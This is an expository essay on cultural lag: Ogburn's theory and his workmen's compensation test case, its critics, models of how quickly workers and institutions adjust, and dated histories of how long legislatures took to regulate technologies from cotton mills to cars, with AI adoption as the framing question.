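# Cultural lag: how fast societies adapt to new technologies, and what that implies for AI

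## What cultural lag means and which speeds are being compared

Cultural lag is the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of the laws, customs, skills and institutions that deal with it. The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn introduced the term in *Social Change* (1922). Scholars have disputed ever since whether anyone can measure such delays, and artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. The economist Levy Yeyati (2026) points out in *Too fast to adjust* that generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did.

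Briggle and Mitcham, in the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, call the car Ogburn's classic case: cars soon went much faster than horses, and road builders took some time to catch up. The United States had about 10,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, 470,000 in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920 (Federal Highway Administration, *Our Nation's Highways 2026*, 2026). Some adjustments came early. New York got its first traffic police in 1902, at about the time the city was posting its first traffic signs (Eno Center for Transportation, *The Life of Eno*). Cleveland had a traffic light in 1914, operated by a policeman with a switch in a booth on the sidewalk (Smithsonian Magazine, *A Brief History of the Stoplight*). But much of what drivers now take for granted came later. In *The Big Change*, Frederick Lewis Allen (1952) placed automatic traffic lights, concrete roads with banked curves, one-way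 streets and numbered highways between 1918 and 1930. By then millions of Americans were already driving, many on roads that dated from the carriage era.

### Material culture, adaptive culture and two dates

Ogburn's theory distinguishes two parts of the culture that a society hands down to its children. Material culture consists of physical things such as tools, machines, buildings and goods. Adaptive culture consists of the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those material conditions. Much of culture belongs to neither. The rules for handling a machine are wholly adaptive, whereas religion is adaptive only indirectly. Ogburn considers the family partly adaptive, because it changes when people earn their living differently, but affection between its members does not depend on factories.

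Ogburn claimed that these parts of a culture depend on one another and change at different rates. When industry changes, schools have to change too, and they usually do so later. He drew this as two lines, one for material conditions and one for the adaptive culture that goes with them. In the sketch below, the double strokes stand for the old state and the dots for the new.

```
                               a         b
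Material conditions  ==========|....................
Adaptive culture     ====================|..........
```

Cultural lag is the time between when material conditions change and when customs adjust to the change. Ogburn called this a period of maladjustment, because the old customs still govern the new conditions.

Ogburn illustrated the lag with American forestry. Early settlers had more trees than they wanted, so cutting and burning made sense. Then the population grew and industry needed timber, but the cutting went on as before. He placed point a around 1875, when settlement had reached the Pacific and railroads and factories were multiplying, and point b, the turn to conservation, no earlier than 1904. That gives a lag of at least a quarter of a century, and he conceded that many private owners were still felling in the old way in 1922.

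Both dates are imprecise. The date a law passed is easy to look up, but point a is when people *should* have started to act, which is partly a judgement. Ogburn wrote that change is often gradual, so the start and end of a lag are blurred, and that any arrangement will start to look late once somebody thinks of a better one. He added that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag, because plenty of proposals are bad. The choice of point a can greatly change the length of the lag. For the car, putting it at 1910, when under half a million vehicles were on the road, gives a lag of up to twenty years in Allen's list of novelties, while putting it at 1918, when there were 6.2 million, gives twelve at most.

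Ogburn thought people could conceivably work out an adaptation in advance and apply it as the material change occurred, though this would take a great deal of planning and foresight.

### Four clocks

People who argue about how fast societies adapt are often measuring different things. "Adaptation speed" can refer to at least four intervals, and for the same technology one can be short and another long.

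| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | somebody invents the technology | people in a given country first use it |
| Spread | people first use it | most of its eventual users have it |
| Response | use is widespread | a working legal, social or organisational answer is in place |
| Recovery | the working answer is in place | the people whom the change harmed have recovered |

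Economists call the interval on the invention clock the adoption lag. The interval on the response clock is the adaptation lag, which comes closest to what Ogburn meant by cultural lag. The spread clock should be paired with a measure of how intensively a technology is used, because a technology can be present in every office and do very little there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* describes a "slow diffusion" camp that considers user sign-ups a misleading measure and deep economic integration the right one. Their opponents reply that electricity transformed the economy even though it took decades to produce measurable productivity gains.

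Measuring how long a society takes to respond requires deciding what counts as a response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper about AI in robots and other physical machines, counts the lag as over only when there is an institutional response able to deal with the consequences. Public statements and preliminary consultations are not enough. The paper also separates the delay by cause. Governments may lack the data to see the change in time, which it calls observational lag. Or they may see the change but have institutions unsuited to it, as when labour agencies organise their work around jobs and firms while robots take over single tasks within a job. The paper names a distributive lag as well, and argues that economic change gets harder to absorb, socially and politically, as that gap widens.

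That last kind of delay belongs mostly on the recovery clock, which people tend to forget. Even an excellent law can come too late for the people whose trouble prompted it. If a state starts paying for injuries at work, a man who lost his hand the year before may get nothing. Some people recover without any law, so in practice this clock often starts before one passes.

The speed of AI adoption can vary widely by use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often needs another three to five years before widespread deployment, for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and training of physicians. If all three are required, the slowest one, called the binding bottleneck, determines when widespread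 deployment can happen.

Medicine's slow spread of new products may also shorten its adaptation lag, because regulators act before most patients meet the product. Perhaps it even allows the adjustment in advance that Ogburn thought conceivable. Programmers mostly faced no such review before adopting their tools, so any new rules or habits their work turns out to need will have to come after the tools are everywhere.

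### The half-life of adjustment

Recovery rarely has a clean end date, because a few people always take much longer than the rest. Researchers therefore often report a half-life: the time in which half of those displaced or unadjusted have adjusted. Suppose the unadjusted leave that state at a constant yearly rate r. The share still unadjusted after t years is then e^(−rt), and setting this equal to one half gives

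half-life = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.69 / r.

In an invented port, new cranes put 1,000 dockers out of work, and the dockers find settled jobs at a rate, r, of 0.10 a year. The half-life is 0.69 / 0.10, or about seven years, so some 500 are still without settled work after seven years, 250 after fourteen and 125 after twenty-one. The average wait is 1/r, or ten years, which is longer than the half-life because some dockers wait much longer than others. At a rate of 0.35, the half-life would be two years.

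The formula can make adjustment look more successful than it is. If dockers find work at a rate of 0.05 a year and give up looking at the same rate, the number still searching also halves every seven years, yet only half of them ever work again. The result therefore depends on whether a study counts those who gave up as having adjusted. The formula's other weakness is that it assumes a constant rate, when the speed of the original change can affect that rate.

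### Why speed can matter when the end state is the same

If a trade has 100,000 workers spread evenly over forty-year careers, 2,500 retire each year. Suppose a machine eventually does all of their work. If the jobs disappear evenly over forty years, retirement covers the whole loss and nobody has to be dismissed, provided that young people see what is coming and train for something else. If the same jobs disappear over four years, only 10,000 people retire in that time, and the other 90,000 have to find other work in mid-career.

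Courts can also fail because they can decide only so many cases a year. Suppose a new product will cause 200,000 lawsuits, and the courts can decide 5,000 extra cases a year. If the lawsuits arrive evenly over forty years, the courts keep pace. If they all arrive within four years, the courts decide 20,000 in that time and need another thirty-six years to clear the rest. An institution's absorptive capacity is the number of cases, retrainees or licences it can process in a year, and a backlog starts once the load exceeds it. Schools have a similar built-in limit, since a child takes about twelve years to go through school and a new curriculum needs that long to reach its first complete cohort.

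Levy Yeyati builds this into a model of retraining. The number of workers who finish in a year is Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)), where U is the number in the queue, Z the most that the system can process in a year, and ρ the rate at which a worker would finish if there were no queue. With invented values of 100 places a year for Z and 0.5 for ρ, a docker who arrived alone would have a 50% chance of finishing within about 1.4 years. If all 1,000 dockers arrived together, the queue would take more than five years to halve. In the model, some of those waiting leave the labour force permanently.

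He then compares two paths to the same level of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 percent on the slower path and 26 percent on the faster one. These figures come from a calibrated model and depend on retraining capacity staying fixed. Governments and firms can add retraining places but, as Levy Yeyati notes, not instantly.

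Before the idea was treated mathematically, Polanyi (1944) argued in *The Great Transformation* that the rate of a change often matters as much as its direction, and that governments can more often influence the rate. His example was enclosure in England, in which landlords fenced off open fields and commons, often to graze sheep. The Crown opposed enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s but failed to stop it, and later historians concluded that its laws were useless. Polanyi replied that the laws had slowed enclosure until it was "socially bearable", which gave the dispossessed time to find other work. This was an early defence of gradualism, the policy of spreading a beneficial but disruptive change over a longer period. His evidence is thinner than his prose suggests, because he admits that the laws seem never to have seriously obstructed the enclosers and gives no estimate of how fast enclosure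 would have gone without them. The distinction between rate and direction holds even though the example is weak, and *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), a commentary from the Ottawa research centre CIPS, says that scholars of international political economy have mostly neglected it.

Ogburn worried that different parts of society change at different rates. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler placed the limit on adaptation in people rather than institutions. He argued that human beings can respond only so fast, and that too much change in too short a time makes them ill. He described this as a real sickness that many people already had, but acknowledged that he relied partly on anecdote and informed opinion where hard data were lacking. Whether he was right is a question for studies of mental health.

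The pace of technological change also affects how many adjustments a society is making at once. If each adjustment takes 25 years, two or three are under way at any time when a new one becomes necessary every ten years, and twelve or thirteen when a new one becomes necessary every two. Ogburn expected lags to "pile up" as technology accelerated, and thought people might eventually make the overdue adjustments all at once, by revolution. He said his analysis could not support a definite prediction.

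Slow change does not guarantee that a society will adapt well. American forests were cleared gradually, which may be part of why so few people acted. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies (2025)* models jobs and wages and finds that if AI adoption reaches the scale of past automation by 2030, workers cannot move between occupations fast enough to absorb the shock. But it also finds that the gradual automation of earlier decades left lasting wage gaps, because the exposed occupations cluster together and workers who leave one tend to land in another. Slower adoption also postpones any benefits of the technology, which arguments for delay have to take into account.

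### What each kind of evidence can measure

Historians who date inventions, laws and agencies can measure the adaptation lag, though they face the same trouble Ogburn had with point a. Economists who compile diffusion statistics measure the invention and spread clocks, and intensity of use where the records allow. Labour economists can follow displaced workers for decades to measure recovery times and half-lives. For mental health, the best evidence often comes from natural experiments, in which a change reached some people or places earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers can then compare the groups to see whether the technology did harm, and sometimes whether the harm faded. Anthropologists and sociologists who return to one community over many years can catch slow effects that a short survey would miss, but they usually have no second community to compare.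 Experimenters can count how many rounds a group needs to settle on a new norm, in settings much simpler than a country. Economic modellers observe none of these things directly, but unlike historians they can run the same change at different speeds.

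## Ogburn's theory, its test case and its critics

Ogburn gave many examples of cultural lag but tested only one in detail, the American laws on workmen's compensation. These laws require employers to pay injured workers a set amount based on the injury, regardless of fault and without a court case. Ogburn said beforehand that the facts would have to show that the old law suited the new conditions of work worse than it had suited the old ones, and worse than the new law did. He could then date the change in industry and the change in the law.

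### From suing to compensation

Before factories, most Americans worked on farms or made things by hand. Ogburn reasoned that because their tools were simple and accidents were few, the common law of negligence served them well enough. Under that law, a court determined who was at fault and made that person pay. A man gored by a vicious bull that had got loose, for example, might recover damages.

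Machinery made accidents common, and as industry grew the courts accepted three defences for employers. An employer did not have to pay if the injured man had accepted the ordinary risks of the job by taking it, had been careless himself, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's carelessness. The earliest such cases Ogburn cites date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States. State legislatures began to weaken these defences in 1885, but most did so only partly, and many changed the rules only for railways.

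Most injured workers still got little. When New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents, it found that 44 percent of the victims had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. Those who did collect often had to wait, and in Illinois only 53 percent of them had their money within two years. Legal expenses took between 10 and 50 percent of what courts awarded. Compensation laws made payment almost automatic. They also gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, and accident frequency in a group of iron and steel plants fell by about half in the years after 1912. Ogburn acknowledged that firms had other reasons to protect good workers from injury.

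Ogburn had strong evidence that the old law was failing by 1910, but much weaker evidence that it had once worked well. Nobody had counted the early accidents, and he inferred that they were rare from the tools in use at the time.

### Dating the need

The end of the lag was easy to date. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, but 22 had one by 1915 and 40 by 1920. Ogburn dated it to 1915, give or take two or three years.

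The start was harder. For 1870 he had a census figure of 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade, but no record of how many of them died at work. So he borrowed a rate from 1913, when the statistician Frederick Hoffman had put fatal accidents at 0.73 per 1,000 working men. Ogburn removed farmers, soldiers, sailors and a mixed remainder from the calculation, to leave roughly the men whom a compensation law would cover, and this raised the rate to about 1 per 1,000. Then

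3,500,000 × 1/1,000 = 3,500 deaths in 1870.

Figures for 1917 showed about 30 disabilities lasting four weeks or more, and about 100 shorter ones, for every death. At the same ratios, there would have been roughly 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones in 1870. Ogburn estimated that there were 300,000 deaths from 1870 to 1910.

The calculation assumes that the risk of dying at work was the same in 1870 as in 1913, and that the ratio of injuries to deaths was too. Ogburn knew he could not show either, and called the result "information better than none at all". Later figures suggest that the first assumption may be wrong. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that the death rate in coal mines rose by about a fifth between the 1890s and the 1900s, while the rates on railways and in metal mines seem to have fallen.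 If rates changed that much within twenty years, they could have changed a good deal in forty-three. Ogburn argued, correctly, that even half the rate would leave a fairly large number of accidents.

But an exact count would not have settled the date either, because Ogburn never said how many deaths a country must have before it needs such a law. He chose 1870 partly because it was the earliest census year with comparable figures on occupations. He ruled out the years before 1840 because industry was small and the first American suit over a fellow worker's carelessness came only in 1841. He placed the start of the need between 1850 and 1870 and put the lag at "about a half-century", though those dates give a lag of 45 to 65 years.

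Measuring the lag from 1884 would require less hindsight. Ogburn notes that Germany had a compensation plan that year, which gave American legislatures their first working national system to copy. Counted from then, the American lag is about thirty years.

The forestry case has the same difficulty. Ogburn got his lag of at least a quarter of a century by counting from around 1875, but he also thought the country should perhaps have set aside some permanent forests early in the nineteenth century. By that standard the lag was closer to a hundred years.

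### Why customs change late

Ogburn thought that customs in general persist because people form habits, respect tradition, press one another to conform and forget the unpleasant parts of the past. An old custom usually still has some use, and keeping it is easier than inventing another. Vested interests, the classes that benefit from existing arrangements, also resist any change that would leave them worse off.

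He added reasons specific to lag. Sometimes nobody has yet invented the institution that people need, though this cannot explain the American delay, since the German plan already existed. Sometimes the obstacle is almost mechanical, as when most state legislatures met only every two years, often briefly. A subway company once tried to get its passengers to board by the end doors and leave by the centre ones, but gave up, partly because so many people would have had to change a habit. Governments are also further removed from factories than companies are, so they tend to adjust later.

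A custom may also depend on something that has not changed. Unrestricted logging came from a general belief in exploiting resources. That belief still worked well in business, so people found it hard to abandon for forests alone. People's strong approval also protects some institutions, such as monogamy or the American Constitution.

The reason for the lag that best fits workmen's compensation is that groups in a society have different needs. Industrial workers needed the law, but representatives of the whole population had to pass it. Ogburn thought the delay would have been shorter if everybody had been at risk of injury at work.

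Ogburn spent part of his later career on the kind of planning needed to adjust in advance. According to the historian Godin (2010), in *Innovation Without the Word*, Ogburn directed a committee on social trends for President Hoover. Its 1933 report recommended slowing changes that came too fast as well as speeding up those that lagged. In the same report, Ogburn and his colleague Colum Gilfillan estimated that the median time between an invention's origin and its readiness for the market was 33 years. By 1937 Ogburn was arguing that the interval before an invention came into full use was long enough for study and planning. That was a reasonable hope when the median was 33 years, but it is much weaker for a technology that spreads in two or three.

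### Objections, and Ogburn's reply

Godin lists Woodard (1934) and Schneider (1945) among the sociologists who took up the idea in the following decades, often to criticise it. Much of the difficulty lies in dating the start of a lag, which depends on a judgement about what people ought to have wanted. Briggle and Mitcham similarly argue in *Cultural Lag* that closing a lag involves decisions about the good life and the ideal society, so "catching up" is the wrong description.

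The idea can also become circular. If the only evidence that the old law was a bad fit is that a legislature eventually replaced it, the bad fit cannot explain the replacement. Ogburn mostly avoids this problem in the compensation case, because workers who got nothing, or waited two years, are evidence of a bad fit whether or not reform followed. His shorter examples are more open to the objection. He suggested that legislatures elected by locality no longer suited a country with railways and telephones, and admitted that nobody knew what should replace them. It is hard to see what evidence could count against that claim.

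Ogburn's choice of cases is another weakness. He said openly that he would consider only cases in which customs did not change before material conditions did. Such cases can illustrate a lag, but they cannot show how common lags are. Osborne's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, identifies this kind of selective bias along with ambiguous terms, and argues that nobody can measure, falsify or replicate the hypothesis. That conclusion is too strong for workmen's compensation, where another researcher could repeat Ogburn's steps with better data and might get a different answer, but it is more accurate for most of his other cases.

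Osborne also objects that the hypothesis presumes an integrated culture, one whose parts once fitted together. Ogburn did tend to write this way. He described the old farm family as an excellent adjustment to farm life, though he added that there were no doubt "tyrannies" in it, which might have mattered more to the wives and children. But he also reported a study by the sociologist L. T. Hobhouse that found no strong link between the material culture of simpler peoples and their institutions. Some hunting peoples were polygamous and others monogamous. Still, Ogburn's argument requires only that the parts fitted worse after the change than before it. This is a smaller assumption than perfect harmony in the past, but he still had to show it case by case.

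Another criticism concerns causes. The psychologist Allport (1924), in *Social Change: An Analysis of Professor Ogburns Culture Theory*, thought the chapter on lag was brilliant and convincing, but objected that the theory behind it treated culture as something with laws of its own. He argued that only people cause social change. A party of engineers, chemists and mechanics who landed empty-handed in a wilderness could, he thought, build a creditable civilisation within a few years, because what matters in a culture is the habits and skills of its members. He concluded that Ogburn's laws describe social change without explaining it. Much of the review defends inherited differences in intelligence between peoples, which has aged badly, but his point about causes does not depend on it.

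Many readers have also accused Ogburn of technological determinism, the view that technology by itself decides how a society develops, and some of his writing supports the charge. In 1938 he wrote that "what you do is likely to be determined by technology". But Godin shows that he often called inventions only one source of change, and that from the mid-1940s he stressed other causes and people's relative freedom to choose. In 1922 he had already conceded that religion or science sometimes changes first and material things follow. He put technology first in modern times because, he reasoned, people took up steam power to save effort rather than to suit a new form of family or a new moral code, yet steam changed both the family and the position of women.

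Ogburn replied to his critics in a 1957 article called "Cultural Lag as Theory". He defined a lag as occurring when one of two connected parts of culture changes earlier or more than the other, and they fit less well than before. Either part may change first, so the definition no longer requires technology to be the cause. He also insisted that lag was a theory, "more than merely a new term in the language", because it states a relationship. That relationship is loose, however, and doesn't specify how long a given lag should last.

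The economists Brinkman and Brinkman defended Ogburn's theory in 1997. They argue that the concept helps people identify and explain social problems, anticipate new ones and find policies for them, and that it combines economic and social analysis, which mainstream economics keeps separate. They also quote the complaint that a theory with "lags" in it can be reconciled with "virtually any configuration". The best answer to that complaint would be a forecast of which institution will fall behind and by roughly how much.

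Stephen Alter argues in his thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* (1988) that the idea stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, despite all this, because it let social scientists take sides on the issues of the day while appearing only to measure. Ogburn's own list of lags supports this explanation, since it includes child labour laws, social insurance, industrial unions and a wider life for women outside the home.

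### Who wanted the compensation laws

Fishback and Kantor re-examined Ogburn's test case by asking who stood to gain from these laws, and when. They found that by about 1910 employers, workers and insurers all stood to gain.

Workers got higher payments and better insurance than they could buy for themselves. Employers escaped the risk of large court awards. The new benefits cost them more on average, but they could pass part of that cost on through lower wages. Among non-union coal miners, wages fell by enough to offset the whole gain in expected benefits, while unionised miners lost much less. Insurers gained a new market and were collecting $114 million a year in compensation premiums by 1920.

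The three groups needed a law because they could not achieve the same result through private contracts. American courts generally refused to enforce an agreement in which a worker gave up his right to sue before an accident happened.

Fishback and Kantor argue that nobody had struck this bargain in 1890 because the old system still suited many employers. That changed as unions won laws that weakened the three defences and judges in some states weakened them too. Seven states had such laws for work outside the railways in 1900, and 23 did by 1911. Over the same years workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490 a year, and premiums for accident and liability insurance rose from $63.7 million to $225.3 million in constant dollars. In Washington State the price of liability insurance for a model new plant more than tripled. Around 1900 the American Federation of Labor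 wanted to strip employers of their defences and keep the right to sue. It came out for compensation in 1909 because many injured workers still got nothing under the liability laws, and lawyers and insurers kept much of the money.

Differences between states support the same conclusion. Fishback and Kantor sorted the 48 states by when they adopted workers' compensation and compared their circumstances around 1910.

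| | Adopted before 1913 | Adopted 1913–16 | Adopted after 1916 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| Already had a law limiting employers' defences | 64% | 56% | 25% |
| Workforce in manufacturing | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Index of accident risk in manufacturing | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.98 |

They then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. A law limiting employers' defences raised the chance that a state would adopt compensation in a given year by 7.9 percentage points. Union strength had the largest effect of any factor, and states where many people had voted for Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive ticket in 1912 also adopted compensation earlier. The danger of a state's manufacturing industries made little difference.

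That last result is awkward for Ogburn, who dated the need for the law by counting accidents. But the index measures only how dangerous a state's mix of factories was, not how many people worked in them. States with more of their workforce in manufacturing did adopt the law earlier, as Ogburn's theory would predict.

The state-by-state record also makes 1915 look less solid as an end date, because that average hides long delays with different causes. New York's highest court threw out the state's compulsory law in 1911, so the state had to amend its constitution before it could pass another in 1913. Missouri's legislature passed a law in 1919, but voters rejected it and a second law before accepting a third in 1926. Lawyers protecting their income from damage suits had helped to delay it. Mississippi was the last state to adopt a law, in 1948, as Fishback notes in an encyclopedia article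 on the subject.

### Lag and bargaining

Interests and bargaining explain more of the timing of the American laws than lag does. An employer in 1880 could usually win in court, so he had little reason to offer injured workers anything, and few workers belonged to unions that could make him. This could explain the delay even if everyone had quickly noticed that machines were dangerous.

Ogburn treated the law of negligence as an old custom that had outlived its conditions, but judges developed the three defences that made it so hard on workers from about 1840, while industry was still young. The law had therefore adjusted to industry quite quickly, in the employers' favour. Whether it was then out of adjustment for half a century depends on whose interests one considers. Ogburn judged it from the side of injured workers and of the public that supported them when they could not work, which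 is defensible, but he did not present this as a choice.

Bargaining inside each state does not easily explain why so many countries adopted workers' compensation at around the same time. Ogburn's list has Germany and Austria in the 1880s, Britain, France, Italy, Norway and Denmark in the 1890s, and more than a dozen other places by 1910. In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi argued from such coincidences that societies with quite different political creeds were protecting themselves against the same pressures of an industrial market economy. Countries also copied one another, so the coincidence is less striking than it looks. Even so, the spread of machine work is the obvious common cause, and the theory of lag at least points to it.

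Studying lag also involves counting the people who were hurt while the parties had no reason to agree, which a history of interests can overlook. Ogburn's figure of 300,000 deaths may be a poor estimate, but he was right to estimate that harm.

The American economist Thorstein Veblen had joined the two explanations before Ogburn. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), he argued that institutions are products of past circumstances and so never quite fit the present. He also argued that the rich feel the least pressure to change because their wealth shelters them from it, which makes interests part of the reason for the lag.

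The economist Carlota Perez makes a similar argument about whole economies. She counts five technological revolutions since the late eighteenth century, each lasting roughly half a century. In the first decades of each, the new technology spreads among institutions that suited the previous one. The mismatch grows until there is a crisis, usually after a financial crash. Institutions that let most people benefit emerge only after that, through political conflict. Her account has some of Ogburn's problems, since five cases are few and she dates the turning points with hindsight. But she does treat the adjustment as a political conflict whose outcome is open.

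Bargaining also takes time, so Polanyi's argument about the rate of change applies even if interests explain everything else. American unions pressed for liability laws for more than twenty years before they decided they wanted something different, and employers changed sides only after they had seen the lawsuits and the insurance bills. Each group had to live with one arrangement for a while to find out what it would accept instead. If working conditions had changed faster, the groups would not have learned any faster, and more people would have been exposed to the machines in the meantime.

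## Dated histories of how long laws and regulators took

Workmen's compensation was one law about one kind of harm, so it cannot show how long legislatures usually take. The table adds dates for six other technologies. It lists the first law separately from the first properly enforced law, because the gap between them was often long.

| Technology | Widespread use | First law | First law with real enforcement | What prompted the enforced law |
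|---|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton mills | 1790s | 1802 | 1833 | Inquiries into child labour |
| US river steamboats | 1820s | 1838 (some states from 1826) | 1852 | A run of fatal explosions |
| British railways | 1840s | 1840 | 1889 | Armagh collision, about 80 dead |
| US medicines | Late 1800s | 1906 | 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 107 dead |
| US airlines | Late 1920s | 1926 | 1926 | Lobbying by the industry |
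| US cars | 1910s | 1901 (state speed limits) | 1966 | Ralph Nader's book and a scandal at General Motors |

The dates of widespread use are rough, for the reasons that troubled Ogburn, but in five of the six cases an enforced law came about 25 to 60 years after the technology became common. Airlines are the exception, because Congress regulated them before most Americans had flown.

### Laws without inspectors

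In 1800, British cotton mills employed about 20,000 apprentices, often children under ten sent by parish authorities, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Parliament passed its first factory act in 1802. The act limited apprentices to twelve hours of work a day, banned night work and relied on local magistrates to appoint visitors to the mills, according to The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*.

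Many counties appointed visitors, but Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that the appointments tailed off and the visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly failed to register, though Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the act, was one of the few who kept doing so. A House of Lords committee documented the failure in 1819, and Parliament passed another act that year that again relied on magistrates. Parliament did not create salaried inspectors until 1833. By 1878 their remit covered almost all of manufacturing, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*.

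American steamboat regulation followed a similar course. In 1824 the Aetna exploded in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a bill on boilers failed in the House. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826 and five other states followed. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, reports that these laws did almost nothing because a state could regulate only travel inside its own borders. Congress passed the first federal safety law in the summer of 1838, after the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati that April and killed 151 people (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*).

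The 1838 act required a boiler inspection every six months but set no standard for it. Inspectors earned their income from $5 fees paid by boat owners. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent, and without a pressure test inspectors could learn very little from even a careful look at a boiler. In 1852 Congress set up a federally funded Steamboat Inspection Service for passenger boats. Its inspectors tested every boiler each year with water at one and a half times working pressure, licensed engineers, and could order changes at any time. The 1852 act still did not cover ferries, tugs or any steamer under 150 tons, as Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported in 1853.

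The first law on medicines, the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, was enforceable but mainly policed labels rather than safety. In 1937 an American company sold a new drug dissolved in an untested, toxic solvent, and 107 people died, according to Pharmaceutical Executive. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing ethanol. In June 1938 President Roosevelt signed a new act that required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although an application went through automatically if the regulator, the FDA, did not act in time.

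Until 1962, drug makers in the United States did not have to show that their drugs worked. In 1966, the FDA commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs that it had approved on safety alone. A new law can therefore leave regulators with years of old decisions to revisit.

The British Parliament provided for railway inspectors in 1840, ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester line opened, but for decades the inspectors could only recommend most safety equipment to the companies. In June 1889 part of an excursion train ran away near Armagh in Ireland and hit the train behind it. Parliament made continuous brakes and modern signalling compulsory on passenger lines that August.

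### Why airlines were early

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the US government license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate crashes when American airlines carried only a few thousand passengers a year. Aircraft makers and operators had lobbied for it because they thought the public would not fly, and investors would not pay, until somebody vouched for the safety of the planes. The government was also a leading customer, through its air mail contracts. This is close to the adjustment in advance that Ogburn thought conceivable.

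New aviation laws continued to follow disasters after early regulation. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, which took over control of the airspace.

### What the cases have in common

Disasters usually determined when a law passed. Langlois and colleagues quote the historian Louis Hunter, who thought that "the shock of individual disasters" moved legislators more than the total loss of life did. But steamboat explosions in 1824 and 1830 had produced only failed bills and a research grant. A disaster seems to lead to a law when somebody already has a bill ready. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill when the Moselle blew up. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug companies for more than two years, and his bill was stalled until the effects of thalidomide on newborn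 babies became known in 1962 (Pharmaceutical Technology). Most of those babies were born abroad, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market.

Laws also tend to come sooner when the harm is easy to count and to blame on the technology. Newspapers could count the dead after a steamboat explosion, much as reformers of urban sanitation could use death registers. Statisticians tracked American road deaths from the 1920s, but each crash killed only a few people and most of the blame fell on drivers, just as steamboat engineers had been accused of drunkenness and bad character. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) argued that the design of cars killed people too. General Motors was then found to have hired detectives to investigate him, and amid the scandal Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966.

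The laws that worked had salaried inspectors with a test to apply. Many also had some industry support. Western steamboat owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and backed the licensing of engineers. In return, they got rid of an 1838 rule that treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence. Car makers came to accept federal standards partly because the alternative was a different set in each state. Fishback and Kantor found similar bargaining behind workmen's compensation.

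### How far to trust the dates

A legislature eventually acted in all six cases, so they cannot show how often a technology needed no law, or needed one and never got it. The start dates are also open to dispute. The 1938 drug act came about half a century after factory-made medicines became common, but only two years after sulfa drugs, the new class that killed people in 1937, reached the American market. Congress looks slow or fast depending on which start date is used.

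The lack of a control group is a more serious problem, because people may have become safer anyway. Langlois and colleagues tested this for steamboats by counting explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. The five-year average fell by about 80 percent between the late 1820s and the years just before the 1852 act, mostly because of better equipment. Boat builders had replaced cast iron with wrought iron in boiler heads, and a new pump kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The act Congress passed in 1838 had no measurable effect.

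After the 1852 act, the steamboat explosion rate fell almost at once by roughly another three-quarters. Langlois and colleagues extended the earlier trend to estimate the rate without the act, and the actual rate for 1853 to 1860 was a little over a third of that estimate. Their estimate for 1860 was still higher than the actual rate in 1853, so the act probably brought the 1853 level of safety more than seven years sooner than it would otherwise have come. These estimates come from an early draft of the paper and project a trend from only 27 years of data.

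They also suggest that research may have done more than regulation. After the 1830 disaster, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up boilers in a quarry and find out why they burst. The team disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into hydrogen and exploded. Few people on the rivers read the report, because only 500 separate copies existed. In 1849 the Patent Office reprinted long extracts in 10,000 copies. The findings therefore took about thirteen years to reach most of the people who ran the boats, a delay that a list of statutes would not show.

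Car safety followed a similar trend. Deaths per million vehicle miles fell from 0.182 in the mid-1920s to 0.055 in 1967, about 3 percent a year, before federal standards could have had any effect. The rate then fell slightly faster, by between 3 and 4 percent a year, to 0.026 in 1987. The standards may have restarted stalled progress, because the rate had improved by less than 1 percent a year in the decade before 1967.

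The time the law takes to adapt is an upper limit on the time society takes, since engineers, owners and customers often adjust first. The delay still did harm. Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed some 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why regulation is difficult to time. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it and make it hard to change. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarizes this Collingridge dilemma as limited knowledge early and limited control later.

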